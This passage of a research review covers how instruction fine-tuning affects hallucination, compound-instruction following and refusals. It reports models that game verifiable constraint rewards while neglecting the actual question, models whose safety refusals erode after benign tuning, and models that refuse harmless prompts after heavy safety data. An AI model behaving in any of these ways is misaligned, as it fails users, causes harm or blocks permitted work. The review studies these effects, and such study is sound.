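A simple model of memory accounts for the order. Suppose that each name corresponds to a vector $k$ and each answer to a vector $u$. One training step on a new fact with answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old name by

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

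where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the similarity between the two names. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, and a random identifier has much less effect. The formula predicts which names do more harm but not how much more. In the table, similarity rises by a little over half while the damage rises fivefold.

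Interference is the best supported of the three explanations, but a narrower habit of guessing could also fit the results. A model might learn to guess only about things that resemble its unfamiliar training examples, and it can easily tell a code from a city. Kaplan and colleagues also tested only facts that the model knew, so their results don't conflict with the finding that it imitates unfamiliar labels when it knows nothing.

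In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found that the loss of accuracy spreads more to questions with similar wording than to questions with the same meaning. They trained models on reasoning questions about unknown people, then tested variants of those questions about people the models knew. Accuracy fell by about 17% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by about 7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. Models trained on unknown people also paid less attention to the name in a question, which may explain why their answers suited the type of question but not the person.

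### Does this happen with ordinary instruction data?

Lists of isolated facts are unlike most instruction data, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 Alpaca examples. They used a larger model to find the examples with factual content and to judge the trained model's answers.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AlpacaEval win rate | Old facts correct at the end | Change from peak | Change from start |
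|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% | – | – |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 | −2.6 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 | +3.1 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 | +4.3 |

The 7.4-point loss is measured from the best accuracy any run reached. The standard model ended only 2.6 points below its own starting point, because learning the format had first made its knowledge easier to express. The harm is modest, and a developer who compared only the base and final models could easily overlook it. Some of Alpaca's labels are false, so true but unfamiliar answers may not account for all of the loss. Training only the attention layers gave the best factual accuracy but lowered the win rate by about three points.

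### What the other remedies cost

A model can avoid false statements by saying less, so a fair comparison has to count the true statements it loses as well.

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOVA, a filter that selects training examples partly by how familiar they are to the base model. The model writes several answers to each instruction, and NOVA measures how consistent they are. It then groups answers with the same meaning and finds the group that matches the label, which is the answer given in the training data. If six out of ten answers fall in that group, the label scores 0.6. NOVA combines this familiarity ranking with a quality ranking and keeps the top examples.

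Llama-3-8B scored 50.5 on FActScore when trained on the 5% of GPT4-Alpaca selected for familiarity and quality, compared with 41.9 when trained on all of it. Its biographies also contained slightly more claims (33.8 instead of 32.0), or roughly 17 true claims each instead of 13, so no information was lost on this test. Dropping the quality ranking and selecting for familiarity alone raised FActScore to 55.6 but cut the score on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction following, from 64.6 to 48.6. Selecting for quality alone gave 43.7 on FActScore, barely better than using all the data. This fits the earlier evidence that training answers can look better to a judge without making the model more accurate.

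**Adding known facts late.** Dang and colleagues' method, KnownPatch, puts a small set of facts the model already knows at the end of fine-tuning. In their hardest test, all the facts before that point were new to the model. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well, so the order mattered. The method doesn't require the model to abstain or shorten its answers. However, these scores cover only facts from before fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the final phase makes the model forget some of the new ones.

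*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) changes the training loss on particular tokens. Software marks the factual parts of each training answer and estimates how poorly supported each sentence is. A mask then limits an extra penalty to the risky factual parts. The penalty grows with $p$, the model's probability for the label token. It is proportional to $-\log(1-p)$, which is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 2.30 when $p$ is 0.9. It applies only if the label would still be the most likely token after the penalty, which keeps the model from switching to a different claim.

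PRISM raised the average of three factual tests by 0.5 points on Qwen3-4B, 2.8 on Qwen3-8B and 1.4 on Llama-3.1-8B. The average of four general tests also rose, although Llama's MMLU score fell by three points. Two of the factual tests supplied retrieved passages with the question, and the third checked whether answers matched a reference text. The tests are therefore better evidence of how faithfully a model uses its sources than of how accurately it remembers facts. None of these averages measures how much correct detail an answer contains, so it is unclear whether PRISM made answers less informative. In the same comparison, NOVA helped on both Qwen models but scored four points below ordinary SFT on Llama, so its benefits may not carry over to every model and dataset.

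**Factuality-aware tuning.** Lin and colleagues designed FLAME to keep facts unfamiliar to the model out of its training answers. A model first identifies which instructions call for factual answers. For those, the base model's own answers replace the human-written ones, while creative and other requests keep the human answers. A second stage uses DPO with separate preferences for helpfulness and factual accuracy. The table gives the average number of claims per biography written by Llama-2-70B.

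| Training | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with five worked examples | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| SFT on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| SFT on human answers, then DPO for helpfulness | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME at both stages | 25.9 | 28.5 |

At the SFT stage, the model lost about one true claim for every seven false ones it avoided. With both stages, it made more true claims and fewer false ones than the model with standard training, and a judge model rated the two about equally helpful. The results were less favourable on a separate set of 141 knowledge questions, where factuality-aware SFT reduced true claims from 21.2 to 19.3 and false ones from 25.8 to 22.4. The percentage of true claims barely changed, so the model was mostly making fewer claims.

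### The price of "I don't know"

Abstention has the clearest drawback. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which the model did not know the answers to half the questions, and replaced those answers with "I don't know". The table shows their results as outcomes per 100 test questions.

| Labels for the unknown half | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, early stopping | 43 | 57 | 0 |
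| "I don't know", early stopping | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| True answers, 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

With early stopping, the model gave about 7 fewer correct answers and 35 fewer wrong ones, which is a good trade for most purposes. Accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% even after 50 passes, so the new labels also prevented most of the harm from long training. The method is harder to apply to long answers. A biography may contain ten facts that the model can already recall and two that it can't, and the right label would leave out only those two.

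Getting rid of the remaining errors requires a model to withhold many more correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough. A common measure of this ability is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Published values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that started with 25% errors had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. Even at 0.85, it had to withhold about 28%.

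Yona and colleagues therefore recommend that models express doubt instead of either answering flatly or declining to answer. "Possibly Hubbard County, but I'm not sure" gives the user the information and warns that it may be wrong. Such hedges are useful only if they match the model's actual uncertainty about each answer, because users can't tell which answers are doubtful if the model hedges all of them.

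### Do leading models guess or abstain?

Yona and colleagues compared leading models using results published in 2025 for SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most models rarely declined to answer and so made many false statements. The more cautious models made fewer but also withheld correct answers. None came close to answering most questions correctly while making few errors.

Unknown facts in the fine-tuning data and later training with rewards could both contribute to these differences. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer scored 2 points, a wrong one −3 and "I don't know" 0, so guessing raised the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 60%. The model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining also scored −3, it guessed instead. Developers of the leading models don't disclose their full training data, so outsiders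 can't tell how much of these models' guessing comes from their instruction examples.

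## What do compound instructions add?

Training on compound instructions makes models better at meeting several demands at once, and some of the gain carries over to simpler requests. The gain is larger when the training answers meet all the demands. However, models often get better at particular kinds of constraint without learning to follow constraints in general. There is little evidence that this training makes a model's statements more accurate. If training rewards only meeting the constraints, a model may stop answering the question.

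### Three ways to combine demands

The parts of a compound instruction can depend on each other in different ways. The examples below are invented.

| Structure | Example | How the parts are related |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel constraints | Explain how a bicycle pump works in under 80 words, as a numbered list, without the word "pressure". | All the constraints apply to the same answer, and each can be dropped without affecting the others. |
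| Chained subtasks | Summarise this report, write a title for the summary, then translate the title into French. | Each output is the input to the next step, so an early mistake spoils later steps. |
| Conditional branches | If the parcel has left the warehouse, give the tracking number. If not, offer to cancel the order, and if the customer declines, suggest a delivery date. | The right steps depend on facts the model has to check first. |

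These structures also affect how developers can reuse training examples. Lu, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Complex Instruction Following for Large Language Models with Mixture-of-Contexts Fine-tuning* that an answer that meets several parallel constraints also meets any smaller set of them. A developer can therefore delete constraints and keep the same answer. This doesn't work for chains. Without the title step in the example above, a French title would no longer be the right answer.

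### Why small failure rates add up

If a model meets each of $n$ independent constraints with probability $p$, it meets all of them with probability

$$P(\text{all}) = p^n$$

For five constraints at 90% each, this is $0.9^5$, or about 59%, so a model that seems 90% reliable would fail about two requests in five. To meet all five constraints 90% of the time, it would need to meet each one about 98% of the time.

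One constraint can also make another harder to meet, as when a short word limit leaves little room for five examples. Lu and colleagues measured this by splitting each IFEval prompt into separate prompts with one constraint each. Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on 13,500 multi-constraint examples and some general conversations, met 54.0% of the constraints when they appeared alone and 49.4% in the original prompts. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 52.5% and 51.9%. The test understates the interference because 305 of IFEval's 541 prompts have only one constraint, according to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026). Still, these models' main problem was failing about half of the constraints even when each appeared alone.

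Lu and colleagues suspected that models give too little attention to some parts of a long instruction. During training, their method supplies the full instruction alongside copies that each contain one constraint, and gives them all equal influence on the answer. This raised the average IFEval score from 48.1 to 52.1 for Llama and from 45.5 to 50.2 for Mistral. Scores on the split prompts rose by similar amounts, so the method seems to have improved how the models handle individual constraints as well as combinations.

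### WizardLM against Vicuna and ChatGPT

The best-known early evidence for complex instructions comes from *WizardLM* (2023), which mainly compared its model with Vicuna-7B. Both models were fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B, WizardLM on 70,000 examples and Vicuna on about 70,000 user conversations. *WizardLM* collected 218 test instructions from online forums, open-source projects and similar sources. They covered 29 skills and were more evenly spread across difficulty levels than Vicuna's own 80-question test. Ten annotators ranked answers from WizardLM, Vicuna, Alpaca and ChatGPT without knowing which model had written each one.

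WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on the new test, but only 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test. Against ChatGPT, WizardLM won 28.0% of comparisons and lost 40.8%. On the hardest items (difficulty of at least eight out of ten), it won 42.9% and lost 35.0%.

WizardLM's win over ChatGPT on the hardest items is weak evidence. Even if all 218 items had been that hard, a lead of 7.9 points would be only about 1.3 standard errors, counting one verdict per item. When GPT-4 was the judge, ChatGPT came out ahead on the hard items. The team thought the human annotators had favoured tidy formatting and given extra credit to code that ran. Accuracy was one of the annotators' criteria, but they gave each answer a single rank, so the results don't show which model made fewer false statements. ChatGPT also wrote WizardLM's training answers, so it would be surprising if a 7-billion-parameter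 model trained on them answered hard questions more correctly than ChatGPT.

The comparison with Vicuna has other problems. The WizardLM team built the test on which its model had the larger lead, and the two training sets differ in topics and format as well as complexity. Alpaca is a better control because the team replaced the answers in its training data with answers from ChatGPT, which also wrote WizardLM's. GPT-4 scored WizardLM 6.2% higher than this version of Alpaca on the team's test. WizardLM still had more examples and a wider range of topics, but the result is some evidence that harder instructions helped.

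### Combined constraints or one at a time?

In *From Complex to Simple*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model can learn constraints separately and then combine them. They took instructions from IFEval and from FollowBench, a benchmark with one to five constraints per instruction, and had GPT-3.5 answer them. They added the instructions whose answers met every constraint to the training data and used the rest as the test set.

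One training set contained mostly instructions with a single constraint, and the other mostly instructions with three to five. Each had only about 260 examples, by the paper's counts. He et al. mixed each set with 10,000 ShareGPT conversations so that the models wouldn't lose other skills. The table shows the percentage of FollowBench prompts on which each model met every constraint, as judged by GPT-4.

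| Model and training | 1 constraint | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, no further training | 39.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 30.9 | 19.1 | 34.2 |
| Vicuna-7B, single constraints | 39.2 | 39.5 | 42.1 | 30.2 | 17.0 | 33.6 |
| Vicuna-7B, combined constraints | 39.4 | 55.9 | 47.5 | 22.3 | 16.7 | 36.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, no further training | 33.1 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 32.6 |
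| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, single constraints | 39.0 | 39.8 | 36.6 | 20.7 | 14.8 | 30.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, combined constraints | 37.0 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 22.4 | 33.6 |

Training on compound instructions gave both models their best average scores, while training on single constraints left both slightly worse than before. The largest gains were on requests simpler than most of the compound training data. Vicuna's score rose by 11 points on requests with two constraints but fell by almost nine on those with four. The data split may explain part of that fall, because the test set contains the instructions that GPT-3.5 failed.

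The experiment slightly favours combined constraints, but the differences are small for a test of this size. Each level has between 50 and 85 prompts, so a single score has a standard error of roughly five points. On the IFEval test prompts, training on combined constraints scored 1.7 points higher than training on single constraints for Vicuna and 0.3 points lower for LLaMA-2.

### Labels that ignore part of the request

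A second experiment by He and colleagues shows how much the quality of the answers matters. They wrote 1,467 new instructions, most with three to five constraints of the types in IFEval. Only 21.5% of GPT-3.5's answers met every constraint. The researchers then had LLaMA-2-13B-Chat answer first, used scripts to find the constraints it had broken, and asked GPT-3.5 to fix them one by one. With this method, 35.0% of the answers met every constraint.

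They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on each set of answers to the same instructions. Before this training, the model met every constraint on 29.9% of IFEval prompts. Training on GPT-3.5's direct answers raised this to 41.2%, and training on the repaired answers raised it to 46.2%. In another comparison, training on 515 examples whose answers met every constraint gave 44.5%, while training on 515 random examples gave 39.0%. Adding constraints to an instruction therefore helps less if the training answer ignores some of them, and teacher models are more likely to miss at least one as the number of constraints grows.

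The improvement did not carry over evenly to new kinds of constraint. On FollowBench, the model trained on repaired answers did much better on prompts that mixed several kinds of constraint (38.8%, up from 25.9%) but worse on prompts about style (74%, down from 84%). Its overall score barely changed.

### Learning longer chains

*Chain-of-Instructions* (Hayati, Jung et al., 2025) tested whether models trained on short chains of instructions could handle longer ones. The researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the instructions in Super-NaturalInstructions, decide which tasks could follow one another, and write the answers to the later steps. This produced 2,933 two-step and 2,187 three-step training examples, to go with 13,410 single tasks. The researchers checked samples of 100 and found that 75% of the two-step chains and 59% of the three-step chains were valid.

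The table gives ROUGE-L scores against reference answers for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Alpaca-7B fine-tuned on different data mixtures. None of the training data contained chains of four or five steps. BBH tests single instructions.

| Training data (Mistral / Alpaca) | Four-step chains | Five-step chains | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.0 / 17.5 | 21.0 / 15.8 | 8.5 / 14.4 |
| Single tasks | 19.2 / 16.4 | 15.2 / 12.9 | 27.7 / 28.7 |
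| Three-step chains only | – | – | 5.8 / 7.0 |
| Single tasks and two-step chains | 47.4 / 40.6 | 37.0 / 33.1 | 24.4 / 28.8 |
| Single tasks, two-step and three-step chains | 55.2 / 53.3 | 46.4 / 44.9 | 29.4 / 27.6 |

Training on short chains helped a great deal with longer ones, while training on single tasks alone didn't help. Training on longer chains helped less with shorter ones. Training only on three-step chains lowered scores on BBH, and adding single tasks to the mixture restored them. With all three kinds of data, Mistral scored 1.7 points higher than with single tasks alone, and Alpaca scored 1.1 points lower. These mixed results don't support Hayati and colleagues' conclusion that chains help with hard single instructions.

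The scores on chains also partly reflect formatting. The reference answers label each step with phrases such as "Task 1 output", which models that had never seen a chain were unlikely to use. In one published example, a model answered both steps correctly but scored only 85.7 because it worded the labels differently. Other evaluations suggest that labels don't explain all of the improvement. When a judge model compared answers to two-step chains, about 70% of the time it preferred models trained on both single tasks and two-step chains to models trained only on single tasks.

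Hayati and colleagues also replaced the answers to later steps with answers from unrelated examples. When Mistral was trained on single tasks and two-step chains, this lowered its score on two-step chains from 70.8 to 53.5. Training on single tasks alone gave 39.7, so the model still benefited from the structure of the chain and the correct first answer. The wrong answers had little effect on BBH scores.

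Training only on chains of one length can also lead a model to invent things. In one test, an Alpaca model trained only on three-step chains had to paraphrase a sentence and then check its punctuation. It added a third step, explaining what the pronoun "them" referred to, although the sentence didn't contain that word.

### Rewarding constraints that a program can check

A program can check whether an answer has fewer than 80 words, so developers can train models on constraints like this without supplying example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This avoids training on faulty example answers, but the model learns to satisfy only what the program checks.

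Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 constraint types for training, called IFTrain, that appear in neither IFEval nor IFBench, their test of 58 unfamiliar types. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on IFTrain's types combined with IFEval's.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Rewards for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
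| Rewards for constraints and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | – | – |

The training clearly helped with new constraints, but models still did much worse on them than on familiar ones. Models trained on one range of values, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, also did worse on limits outside that range. Training on a wider range worked at least as well as training on the exact range used in the test.

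Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints also gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. This supports the earlier finding that training on complex requests can help with simpler ones. IFBench provides little evidence about combinations, since 256 of its 300 prompts contain only one constraint.

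*VerIF* (2025) reports broader transfer. After training on five types of constraint, scores rose on most of the types in IFEval, including some that the training data hadn't covered. The method used code to check some constraints and a judge model to check others. Without the judge model, the score fell from 84.5 to 74.7 on IFEval and from 72 to 59 on CFBench, a Chinese test with a wider range of constraints.

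### When the constraints replace the task

The fall in the AlpacaEval score in the table above reflects a serious side effect: the trained model can neglect the main task while attending to the added demands. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts asked what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit, and added demands about length, keywords and highlighting. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. When the team added a reward for general quality, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but most of the gain on IFBench disappeared.

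Goldstein and colleagues found a similar problem in 2026 when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain. The median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 by step 390. Some answers contained little more than the words the constraints required. The IFBench score rose by 16 points, but scores on two outside tests that use richer constraints fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points.

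Their own training data, LIFT-Train, bases most of the reward on whether each section of a document covers the required content. It did not cause the same collapse. Scores on the two outside tests rose by 0.9 and 0.3 points, which is too little to show much general improvement. LIFT-Train also differs from IFTrain in format and topics, so the team tried a version with prompts more like IFTrain's. Answers did not shrink with that version either, which suggests that the content reward made the difference.

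### How well do newer models cope?

*CCR-Bench* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on 174 tasks. On 64 prompts with closely connected demands about content and format, OpenAI's o3-mini met 75.5% of the constraints but met all of them only 16.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro met slightly more of the constraints (75.8%) but met all of them only 6.4% of the time.

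The prompts have two to six constraints each. If the constraints were independent and equally hard, o3-mini should have met all of them at least 18.5% of the time, which is the rate expected if every prompt had six. The result can fall below that figure because some constraints were much harder than others. The model met 67% of those about format and structure, such as word limits, compared with 83–91% of the other kinds. If most prompts contain one constraint that a model usually misses, its overall result will be low even if it meets nearly all the others.

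Another 70 tasks required models to follow workflows, often with conditional branches or one procedure nested inside another. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 70.0% of the tasks, and GPT-4.1 completed 52.9%. Allowing Qwen3-32B to reason before answering raised its success rate from 15.7% to 38.6%. The training experiments above covered parallel constraints and chains, so they don't show whether training on branches would help.

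Models released in 2026 do much better with parallel constraints when the prompt is well organised. On LIFT-Bench, which asks for documents with up to 80 constraints, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 and Kimi K3 0.95 when each constraint applied to a particular section. When the constraints applied to the whole document and there was no outline, they scored 0.71 and 0.84, although these prompts had far fewer constraints. The scores give credit for each constraint met, so a model can score highly even if many of its answers miss at least one. For example, a model that met each of twenty independent constraints 96% of the time would meet all twenty only 44% of the time.

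### Do compound instructions make answers more accurate?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of compound instructions on factual accuracy. He and colleagues come closest, because they ran TruthfulQA and MMLU before and after training. After training on the repaired answers, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's TruthfulQA score rose from 44.1 to 48.2, and its MMLU score fell from 54.6 to 53.0. But the training data also included 10,000 ShareGPT conversations, which could account for the TruthfulQA gain, since ShareGPT had greatly raised LLaMA's score on that test in the 2023 comparison of twelve collections. He and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on the conversations alone.

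A model can also improve at following constraints without improving at answering knowledge questions, or the reverse. Pyatkin and colleagues' training raised IFEval scores by 11 points, while MMLU scores fell by two. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* reports that methods of choosing examples improved results on knowledge tests but not on IFEval.

Compound instructions could affect accuracy indirectly by changing how much a model writes. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with 10 claims then has a 40% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and an answer with 30 claims has a 79% chance. Requests for more depth or examples would therefore tend to increase the number of false claims even if the model's knowledge stayed the same, while a word limit would tend to reduce it.

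Longer answers can also be less accurate per claim. In the FLAME experiments, standard training for helpfulness roughly doubled the number of claims in Llama-2-70B's biographies, and the share of false claims rose from 47% to 59%. Length was probably not the only cause, since NOVA's biographies became slightly longer and also more accurate.

A fair test of compound instructions would use the same questions and the same teacher, vary only the number of constraints, and count the true and false claims in answers of similar length. MathIF, a set of mathematics problems with one to three added constraints, does part of this by scoring both whether a model follows the constraints and whether its final answer is correct. It can show whether extra constraints lead to more wrong solutions, but not whether they lead to more invented facts.

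## What does ordinary instruction data do to refusals?

Further training on harmless examples often makes a chat model refuse fewer harmful requests. A base model trained only on helpful examples may never learn to refuse. Adding a few hundred refusals to the training data can prevent much of the harm, but too many make the model refuse harmless requests as well. The size of these effects varies with the model, the training settings and even the random seed.

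### How often do tuned models comply?

Developers often take a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and adapt it to their own product. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this by tuning two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly. They first removed examples that seemed to concern safety, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. They trained the models for one pass through the remaining examples, then gave them 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

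Removing those examples could exaggerate the damage, since a developer who used the full collections would keep them. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe no such removal in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, and they still found a large effect. They tuned eight newer chat models with LoRA, using only 1,600 examples per run and three random seeds. On the seven models in their main comparison, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten points in all 21 Alpaca runs and 18 of the 21 Dolly runs. The median rise was 22 points for both datasets.

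Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used even less data in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained all the parameters of two chat models in five passes through 100 examples.

| Study and model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% / 4.5% | 31.8% | 23.9% |
| Qi, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% / 0.6% | 16.1% | 12.1% |
| Cao, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 34–58% |
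| Cao, Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 25–26% | 25–32% |
| Cao, Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 64–68% | 46–52% |
| Guo, Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Guo, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |

The ranges cover the three seeds. Qi and colleagues give two starting rates because they used a different system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) with each dataset. The three teams counted harmful answers differently, so the rows are more useful for before-and-after comparisons than for ranking models.

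*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that harmfulness scores rose substantially in larger models too after tuning on Dolly, reaching 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B.

Ordinary instruction data does not always make a model less safe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same collections through OpenAI's service, and the model became somewhat safer on average. The service's log showed a check against OpenAI's usage policies before it released the model, so the company had probably added safeguards that outsiders can't examine. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several methods that train only a small number of parameters and found that they did not consistently raise or lower safety, though LoRA improved it more often than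 it reduced it.

### How much depends on the training settings?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that the loss of safety during fine-tuning often comes from poor training settings and is avoidable. They cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of updates more carefully.

Earlier results partly support them. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca with different learning rates and batch sizes, the harmfulness rate ranged from 16% to 46%. Even the lowest rate was far above the 0.3% measured before fine-tuning.

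The extreme figures from Guo and colleagues are probably partly due to harsh training settings too. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 after those 100 examples, a large loss of general ability for so little data. With LoRA, the MMLU score barely moved and only 2.4% of answers were unsafe. But LoRA protected less as the data grew, and 44.8% of answers were unsafe after 5,000 examples. For Llama-2, Qi and colleagues found LoRA worse than full fine-tuning (25.2% against 16.1%), so developers can't rely on LoRA to preserve refusals.

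The random seed also affects compliance. Three Llama-3.1-8B models tuned on Alpaca, identical except for the seed, complied with 34%, 47% and 59% of harmful requests. A developer who tested only one of them could badly misjudge the risk. Some tuned models also produce incoherent text, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that judgments about the safety of such text are unreliable.

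### Base models that never learned to refuse

A base model has not been trained to refuse requests, so instruction tuning has no such training to undo. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tuned LLaMA-7B on 20,000 examples from the cleaned version of Alpaca. When they read the model's answers to 50 malicious instructions, they judged 44 unsafe.

The same model usually gave a safe answer when asked for its opinion. It tended to disagree when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would write an argument for the claim if instructed to. Testing a model only by asking for its opinion can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

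Some general collections do teach refusals by accident. For example, ShareGPT contains ChatGPT's refusals, which probably contributed to the low toxicity scores of models trained on it.

### Forgetting, or a habit of complying?

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might lose what it learned in safety training, or that training it to be more helpful might work against its training to avoid harm. They did not test either explanation.

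If forgetting means that the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the evidence is against it. Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate the two kinds of request in each original chat model. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the tuned versions. To measure how well it still worked, they used

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

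where each $\mu$ is the probe's average score for one kind of request and $\sigma$ is the spread of scores within each kind. A retention of 1 means that the probe separates the requests as well as before.

At the end of the user's request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 tuned models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, after the markers that introduce the answer, median retention was 0.38 in models whose compliance had risen by ten points or more and 0.87 in the rest. The requests a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

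The probe was almost perfect on the test that produced these results, partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. On requests from new sources, models with weakened refusals retained 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer, a smaller but still clear contrast. But a probe can show only that information is present, so the experiment doesn't prove that the later change causes the compliance.

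Repair experiments also suggest that knowledge of which requests are harmful survives. Guo and colleagues trained their damaged models on 10 safety examples, and unsafe answers fell to 0%. For models tuned on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. So few examples could hardly teach that knowledge from scratch. But the repair may have made the models too cautious, which the general tests reported for them (MMLU, BoolQ and ARC-Easy) wouldn't show because they don't measure refusals of harmless requests.

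A learned tendency to comply fits these findings better. In ordinary instruction data, nearly every target response starts by complying with the request. Training therefore raises the probability of helpful openings and lowers that of alternatives such as "I can't". Guo and colleagues found signs of this competition in Llama-3.1-8B, where refusal words still gained strength through the later layers but compliance words gained more.

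They also copied the original model's internal state after the final layer into the tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because that state almost completely determines the next token, no matter where in the model the change began.

The answers in instruction data affect how harmful a model becomes, even when the instructions stay the same. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the instructions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on its own answers. It was much less harmful than when they used the same method to train it on the original answers. The paper describes the model as instruction-tuned but links to its base version, so the experiment may not show how well training a model on its own answers protects existing safety training.

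The results for mathematics data are harder to explain by a general habit of complying. Every response in GSM8K answers the question, yet tuning on GSM8K weakened refusals in only one of the eight models that Cao and colleagues tested, OLMo-2-13B. Perhaps models learn to comply with requests that resemble the training instructions, and few harmful requests resemble math word problems. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after tuning on GSM8K, whereas Cao and colleagues found that the same model complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests.

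### Adding safety examples

Bianchi and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding safety examples to the training data. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, turned them into instructions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe replies, most of them refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 from Alpaca and trained LLaMA-7B on each mixture.

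Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and were substantially lower with 500 to 1,000, or about 2–5% of the mixture. The results were similar for LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B.

To test for needless refusals, the researchers used 50 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with excessive caution. Common tests of ability did not reveal this. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, stayed at about 77% regardless of the number of safety examples, and the AlpacaEval win rate stayed between 30% and 34%. A developer who checked only harmful answers and general ability could therefore have chosen 2,000 examples without noticing the excessive caution.

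Safety examples were less effective for Qi and colleagues, who mixed them with Alpaca to tune GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Safety examples added to Alpaca | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

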